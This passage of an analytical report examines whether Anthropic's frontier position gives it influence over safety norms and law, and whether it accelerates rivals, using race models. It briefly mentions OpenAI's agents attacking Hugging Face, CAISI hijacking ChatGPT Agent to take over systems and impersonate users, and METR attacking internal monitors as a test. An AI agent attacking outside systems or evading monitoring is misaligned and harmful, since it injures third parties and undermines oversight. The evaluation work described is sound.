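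## Whether frontier status brings influence over norms and law

Guaranteed access for outsiders is the kind of change that Anthropic claims a frontier company can bring about, because competitors copy such a company and lawmakers listen to it. Anthropic's record since 2023 allows a partial test of this claim. For each practice or law the company has promoted, the questions are who acted first, who followed, whether the practice lasted once it became burdensome, and whether having a top model contributed to the outcome.

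### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of such policies and explained why it found them promising. So a group with no models of its own was promoting the idea almost from the start, though the dates don't show who thought of it first.

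OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, METR's list of such policies also included ones from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. GovAI considers these frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

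Governments also contributed to this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such policies. OpenAI had published its policy months earlier, so Anthropic's example is more likely to explain OpenAI's policy than to explain those that came after the summit.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. In October 2024, the company was still promising "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

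Anthropic used the replacement argument, which is an argument for building frontier models, to justify loosening a rule about when to stop. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

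- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

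Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Leads have usually been short, so Anthropic may well have to decide in such a race. If the ceiling is low, no lead would last, and the first promise would be nearly worthless.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise of more disclosure. It publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

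Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. In a LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant objected that the original policy had clearly described an unconditional commitment, so making it conditional was a massive change. The October 2024 wording supports that reading. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. If a company's example can lead others to adopt a practice, dropping the practice can presumably lead others to drop it too.

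Some, but not all, of Anthropic's revisions have made it easier to compete. In 2024 it doubled the time between full assessments to six months, and in 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand. But in April 2026 it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also records its changes in a public log, so the revisions are weaker evidence of drift than a series of unannounced retreats would be.

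### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

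Amodei's pledge probably determined what Altman promised and when. But OpenAI also had reasons of its own to make a pledge, since its agents' attack on Hugging Face had just shaken confidence in the company and made it risky to promise nothing.

Both companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors.

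Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings and to have broad access and protection from retaliation.

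Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

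| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve substantive talks with staff |
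| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything learned only from staff |

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic named, is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

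OpenAI's programme falls further short of the promise. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was supposed to be an evaluator's main job. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that such work has no set standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

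Anthropic's example therefore changed OpenAI's promises within a day but had much less effect on its actions. Some of the practice also existed before either pledge. METR had reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the company's internal monitoring systems. It reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

### State laws and the draft federal bill

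Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, while the state legislature was still considering it. The bill would make developers of highly capable models publish safety policies, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In August, OpenAI had written to California's governor asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to similar federal or European arrangements.

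In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version when this was politically dangerous for the company. A major developer's support probably made it harder for opponents to call the law unworkable. But this is Amodei's own account, and the law might have passed without Anthropic.

Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. OpenAI, a competitor with a different record, expressed support for the New York law when the governor signed it in December 2025.

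At the federal level, Anthropic has had more success opposing a bad proposal than getting a good one passed. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei argued against a Republican plan to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Congress dropped the plan, but a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed it.

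A year later, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wanted outside experts to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He explained that safety advocates had mostly sought transparency laws until then because little else seemed possible.

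Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which became public on 16 October 2026, was more cautious. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other federal agency could intervene. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

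Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's draft had weaker enforcement and overrode more state law. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules.

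Bullock also suggested in defence that a company might want to limit those powers if it feared a president would misuse them against it. Anthropic had grounds for this fear because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the bill's language on state law, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should set minimum safety rules, let states go further in most areas, and not weaken companies' liability for harm. His critics had no models and took no part in the negotiations, but they seem to have changed Anthropic's position in about six weeks.

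### Trump and the White House accord

President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and doesn't specify how evaluators should work.

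Amodei and Altman had promised independent evaluation two weeks earlier. The accord extended a version of that promise to companies that had not made it, which is a gain if they follow through. OpenAI tied its November programme to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge there. A vague accord can give a company a lower standard to meet.

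Competitors have publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, but it has so far produced no federal limit on pace. Some lawmakers want to go much further than he does. After Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to impose such a ban.

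### Influence without a frontier model

METR has arguably influenced safety practice as much as any developer, although it has never built a frontier model. It helped promote scaling policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI chose it as an evaluator. The day after the accord, its president gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. METR can also pay for ambitious work, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

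Government institutes can change products directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's experts could combine the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent to take control of the computer systems it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute improved the security of its products.

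This influence still depends on the companies' consent, as Anthropic's reported refusal to give the British institute early access to Mythos 5.1 suggests. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgement about what to write and redact in their Hugging Face report.

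Scientists such as Hinton don't need access to be heard, because journalists and lawmakers already know their names. Their letter set out minimum conditions for evaluators, and Anthropic's October terms with METR met some of them. Reuters reported that by then Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations. The letter, the evaluators' own bargaining and the press coverage may each have helped.

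According to AI Futures Project, the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of AI companies, asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two months later, Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan and linked to the letter.

The letter complicates both sides of the argument. Its signatories did not run a frontier company, so it shows that people without control of a leading model can introduce an idea that its developers later adopt. But people probably paid attention because the signatories worked in the industry, and nobody could have written the letter if everyone who worried about AI had stayed out of these companies.

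### What kind of status matters

Amodei's claim that the race to the top works much better at the frontier combines several kinds of influence. A company can have influence because of its models, money, knowledge or reputation, and it may have some of these without the others.

Influence over norms and law looks only weakly linked to having the very best model. Anthropic adopted its scaling policy in September 2023, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. Each time, an OpenAI model held the record on Epoch's index (GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, respectively). Anthropic may have had better unreleased models at some of these points, but competitors and lawmakers could hardly have been responding to models they didn't know about. The company was therefore close behind the public leader at its most influential moments, which supports Mowshowitz's view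 that second place is enough. This evidence doesn't cover a company two years behind, and Anthropic might have had more influence if it had been first.

Capability matters more directly as evidence of risk. In June, Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models endanger banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic could make that case early because it had the model. A developer that reached capabilities only after others had demonstrated them publicly would lose this advantage. But capability can also reduce a company's freedom of action, as when the US government suspended Anthropic's models that same month.

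Revenue gives a company influence in Washington even if it doesn't have a leading model. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, also signed the White House accord. Revenue also pays for lawyers, lobbyists and safety research. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, far more than METR could spend.

Expertise seems to matter most once people have agreed to act and need to know how. METR could describe what an investigator must see, and CAISI could find flaws. A frontier company also has plenty of expertise, but outsiders have reason to discount its advice when its profits are at stake.

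Influence over norms and law depends mostly on trust, which frontier companies can lose by competing. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge and circulated a weak bill, some of the people most inclined to support it came to trust its other promises less. METR's findings are influential largely because METR has less to gain from the results than frontier companies do.

If capability levels off and many companies reach the same level, Anthropic will have less influence from being the first to show new dangers, though it may keep the influence it has as a large employer and taxpayer. If capability keeps rising, new evidence from the best models will matter more, but governments will also have more reason to take over decisions from the companies.

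### The charge that safety rules serve incumbents

Critics have long suspected that safety rules help the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticised Amodei's November proposals on these grounds. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let established companies "close the club behind them". David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic's Jack Clark.

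Anthropic's main reply is that its rules would exempt small companies. Its June framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up like Argil would have no direct duties unless it met both conditions. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them higher compliance costs.

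The threshold also doesn't protect a company that is growing into a serious competitor. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic, assuming it earned four times its third-quarter revenue in a year. The smaller developer would spend a share of its revenue more than 130 times as large. A supporter of the rule can answer that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever builds it, but could still favour public funding for smaller developers' evaluations, or duties that increase with size.

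Le Pogam worries that rules will be too strict for newcomers. The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill points to a different kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak on established companies. Overriding state laws and requiring proof of imminent disaster would help Anthropic and its largest competitors. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that Anthropic would have to obey the bill it drafted.

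Neither charge fits Amodei's public position very well. He has asked for a mandatory wait that would slow the companies whose models contribute most to AI research, and for liability that would expose them to lawsuits even when they obeyed the new rules. These would be strange requests if Anthropic only wanted to protect its business.

A company's draft bill is better evidence of its position than an essay by its chief executive. Anthropic's October draft did not limit the pace of development, although Amodei had made pacing his main cause a month earlier. Cimino said the idea was so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn it into law.

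## When a safety-focused developer speeds up its competitors

Anthropic has asked for slower progress at the frontier, but its presence there may have sped up that progress. A company can speed up its competitors by proving that something is possible, building things they can copy, making them hurry their releases, attracting money and chips to the field, or training staff who later leave. It can avoid some of these effects by staying in second place, but others occur whenever it competes.

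### Proof that something is possible

When a developer demonstrates a new ability, its competitors learn that the ability can be built, even if the developer doesn't explain how. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as the most significant example. Researchers had long speculated that models would gain new abilities if they could compute for longer before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but its release of o1 in September 2024 showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later.

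Anthropic was one of the developers that followed OpenAI into reasoning models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026, reprinted by Inside Retail) reports that Amodei moved researchers to them around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success.

Only the first company to show an ability publicly can speed up the others in this way. Anthropic seems to have recognised this in 2023, when it said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even if it published nothing about them. The time a demonstration saves depends on how far the others had already got. DeepSeek responded to o1 in only four months, so it had probably done much of the work already.

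### Copying and distillation

Competitors can also copy a developer's work. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

A company that keeps its methods and weights private can still lose some of its advantage through distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

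A company can speed up the competitors that copy it without having the best model, as long as it is ahead of them. For a developer six months behind, the second-best American model is nearly as useful to copy as the best. This also limits the harm that one company does, since the copiers could turn to OpenAI if Anthropic closed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about seven months further behind without the American industry to follow, and one company can account for only part of those seven months.

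Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson point out that leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades. Their leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and hiring.

### How rumours of Claude hurried ChatGPT

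In 2022, Anthropic decided not to release the first version of Claude. Amodei said in a podcast interview, which NDTV reported in February 2026, that the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely.

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November. Altman then directed his staff to prepare a competing product as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the rumours brought the launch forward by three or four months.

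Google hurried out Bard in reply to ChatGPT, and Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine. According to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, the Bing chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT despite staff concerns about whether it was ready.

This is the best-documented case of a safety-focused developer speeding up a competitor, although the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic had released nothing, and OpenAI only had to believe that a competing product was coming. A company can therefore lead a competitor to rush a release without releasing anything first, even while it is deliberately holding back.

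The episode is weaker evidence that Anthropic sped up AI research itself. OpenAI was already working on an assistant and a chat interface, so it would probably have launched something similar within months. The rumours led OpenAI to release the product sooner, but it used models that OpenAI already had, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 any earlier. The larger effect on research probably came afterwards, through the investment that ChatGPT attracted.

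Holding Claude back may also have gained some time, since releasing it in the summer of 2022 might have started the same race a few months earlier. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, and OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its own, Codex. This may matter more than a rushed chatbot release because AI developers use programming tools to build their next models.

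Companies without Anthropic's mission also pressure their competitors to move faster. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to improve ChatGPT faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

### Money and chips

ChatGPT's popularity set off a rush of investment across the industry, which frontier developers needed because training costs were rising quickly. In 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that training a frontier model that year would cost about $1 billion. The trend suggested about $10 billion for the following generation. Perrigo noted that investment could dry up if such models disappointed. Each company that makes money from AI therefore makes investors more willing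 to fund the next models, including its competitors' models, and Anthropic can have this effect without being first.

Competition could also leave a competitor with less money. bhauth (2024) defended the release of Claude 3 on these grounds in *Anthropic AI made the right call*. If OpenAI alone had the clearly best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a very large market. With several companies near the top, customers can go elsewhere, so investors should expect lower profits from OpenAI and invest less in it.

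Anthropic may have drawn investment away from OpenAI, but it clearly did not leave OpenAI short of funds. OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion in cloud commitments by December 2025. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have raised even more, or investors might have been less excited about an industry with only one success.

A new developer that buys advanced chips may slow its competitors a little at first but increase the industry's total computing power later. Factories can make only so many of these chips this year, so those that Anthropic buys are unavailable to others. Over several years, large orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

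### Staff who leave

Anthropic itself began with people who left OpenAI, a frontier company, and took their knowledge of how to build a leading model with them. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020, and seven more employees soon joined them. Anthropic says its founding team had led the effort to train GPT-3 and had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power.

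Working near the frontier is enough to teach a company's staff skills that competitors want. If they move to an existing competitor, it gains the skills their old employer loses, though both companies then have any secrets the staff share. If they start a new developer, the number of companies in the race grows. Karnofsky hoped that people from a careful lab would take their experience into government and safety work, but some may instead help a less careful company train its next model.

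Never taking the lead lets a company avoid only the first of these five effects. Staying second therefore prevents less acceleration than it might seem to, though it may make rivals feel less threatened.

### The disputed assurance about the frontier

For a time, many people believed that Anthropic had promised to stay second in what it released. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who helped fund the company early on, said Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, came away with the impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move ahead before catching up.

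Claude 1 and Claude 2, both released in 2023, fit this description because GPT-4 was stronger. Claude 3, released in March 2024, fit it less well. By some measures it was the most capable public model at the time, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and Anthropic advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks.

Some people defended the launch by arguing that the advance was small. Claude 3 was much better than GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science but not on most others, and GPT-4 was already a year old. But when someone later asked Anthropic directly, the company reportedly said that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond the state of the art and that it had no policy against releasing such models.

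Employees denied that there had ever been a commitment to stay behind. One said that, before joining, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Others reportedly said staying behind had been a priority for a while but never a promise.

The public record supports the employees on the narrow question. When Anthropic explained in 2023 why it had begun to release Claude, it made no promise about later launches. But two people who had spoken to Amodei remembered much the same plan to stay behind the frontier, and the company's first launches matched it. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic did intend to stay behind, Amodei made this intention sound firmer than it was, and the company changed its mind without telling the people who relied on it.

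Anthropic benefited from its reputation for restraint. Perrigo reports that many people concerned about AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives because Anthropic had held Claude back. If some of them invested in the company or joined it because they expected it to stay behind the frontier, they have a reasonable complaint, even though Anthropic published no promise to do so.

### Seventeen lead changes

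Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year.

Claude 3's release near the start of this period may have sped up the competition, but the count does not separate its effect from those of other possible causes. Reasoning models also appeared during these months, and several companies had by then raised enough money to train leading models.

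It does suggest that the direct effect of any one release was small. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points on Epoch's index. If a typical leader had not released its model, the best public model would have been slightly weaker for a couple of months. This calculation leaves out how the release affected everyone else's plans, which is the effect in dispute.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

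An extra competitor might raise the risk even if it is no more reckless than the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

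A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and would then have taken an extra risk of ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals this loss, ε/n, which gives

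s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The risk rises when every team knows how capable all the teams are. The most capable team then wins, but it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Extra teams raise it further because the second team is likely to be closer to the first.

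However, more competitors make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that one team wins everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that more safety always slows a team down. The teams choose their level of safety once and cannot learn from each other's research. They all have the same enmity toward each other and the same view of disaster, so the model cannot represent an unusually careful company.

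The effect of adding a safety-focused team depends on how the others react. Suppose a third team joins the two in the first example and always chooses complete safety. If the original teams ignore it, it wins about 4% of the time and the risk falls from 50% to 48%. If they mistake it for an ordinary competitor, they lower their safety to a third and the risk rises to about 66%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a careful company that rarely wins can do far more harm by alarming its competitors than good by being careful.

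Whether information does harm also depends on the assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other over time while safety improves at a fixed rate. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, probably because a firm has more to gain from holding back when its competitor can see it doing so. A careful developer that hides a strong model avoids giving competitors proof of what is possible, but it can also leave them unsure what it has, as OpenAI was in November 2022.

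### Whether one more company matters

The main reply to the charge that Anthropic speeds up its competitors is the replacement argument, which holds that in a crowded field the others would race even without Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) helps explain why this reply is stronger now than it was in 2021.

Gan models the period between AI that automates the programming work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy every company's value, but each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

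| Companies racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third company shortens the period by almost ten months and the fourth by more than three. The fifth makes no difference because the others are already spending the model's maximum on capability research.

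Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's example and adjusted the strength of competition so that three companies would spend 50%, so the numbers are not forecasts. He also assumed that an extra company adds danger only by making the others race harder. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the others may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

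A company already in the race may also be unable to undo its effect by slowing down. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because competitors only partly slow down. This is a reason not to expect much from Anthropic's delays in 2026 unless other companies follow.

### Why nobody can measure the effect directly

How much Anthropic has accelerated AI depends on what its people, investors and competitors would have done without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI. They had led the work on GPT-3, so OpenAI might have built its later models sooner with their help, though it would also have faced less competition. Or they might have gone to universities or other safety groups and stopped contributing to the race.

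The same uncertainty applies to investors. Some of Anthropic's early funders wanted safer AI and might not have backed an ordinary developer. Amazon and Google also invested, but they would presumably have spent much of the money on AI anyway.

Competitors also react to several companies at once. Reuters could trace ChatGPT's launch to one rumour because people remembered the rumour. OpenAI's later decisions followed releases from Google, Anthropic and Chinese companies that often came within weeks of each other, and even the people who made those decisions might not know which release influenced them most.

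Acceleration can also bring some preparation forward. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to the danger of advanced AI. If releasing ChatGPT a few months earlier led governments to start work on AI safety a few months earlier, the public lost less than those few months of preparation time. Anyone who launches a product early can make this argument afterwards, but it may sometimes be correct.

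### A break-even test

The time lost when development speeds up matters because safety researchers learn from the models they have. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. They will therefore have made less progress on safety by the time any given level arrives.

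A safety-focused company's presence at the frontier reduces the total risk if

risk it removes > months of preparation it costs × risk added per lost month

Suppose, for illustration, that the company shortens the world's time to prepare by six months and that each lost month adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. To reduce risk overall, the company would have to remove more than three percentage points by other means, such as its research, its influence on competitors and its own careful behaviour. The table gives the break-even point for other invented values.

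| Preparation lost | 0.1 points a month | 0.5 points a month | 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 6 months | 0.6 points | 3 points | 12 points |
| 12 months | 1.2 points | 6 points | 24 points |

In the earlier example of five developers, the careful company removed one percentage point of risk by being careful. If each month of acceleration adds half a point, two months would cancel that benefit. If the early launch of ChatGPT took away three or four months of preparation, Anthropic would already have needed to do some good in other ways to make up for it. But launching a chatbot early probably takes away much less preparation than a dangerous model arriving equally early, so the episode may have done little harm.

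The risk per month is at least as uncertain as the number of months. Gan's figures imply roughly two percentage points a month when three companies race, but they start from a 75% chance of catastrophe and apply to the period when AI is automating research, when extra time is most valuable. In his model, delay can also raise the risk, because if safety research makes no progress, slower development only prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

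The test is therefore most useful for finding where people disagree. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up AI development very little, so he would think even a modest benefit justifies taking part. A critic who thinks alignment needs decades may doubt that the company removes much risk, and would then object to even a small speedup.

If AI capability levels off below the danger threshold, speeding up competitors will have done no catastrophic harm. If capability keeps rising, each month lost to acceleration probably adds more risk as models approach the threshold. A company could then have been right to accept some acceleration in 2022 but wrong to accept the same amount now.

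## If capabilities level off

The main reasons to expect a low ceiling are shortages of data, electricity and money; slow adoption; and tasks that depend too much on chance for AI to do them much better than a skilled person.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for modest expectations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes them as accepting that capabilities are "likely to increase indefinitely". Interest in the essay surged after the release of GPT-5, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood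 it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support a ceiling on what AI can achieve in the world much more than a ceiling on test scores.

### Data, computing power and adoption

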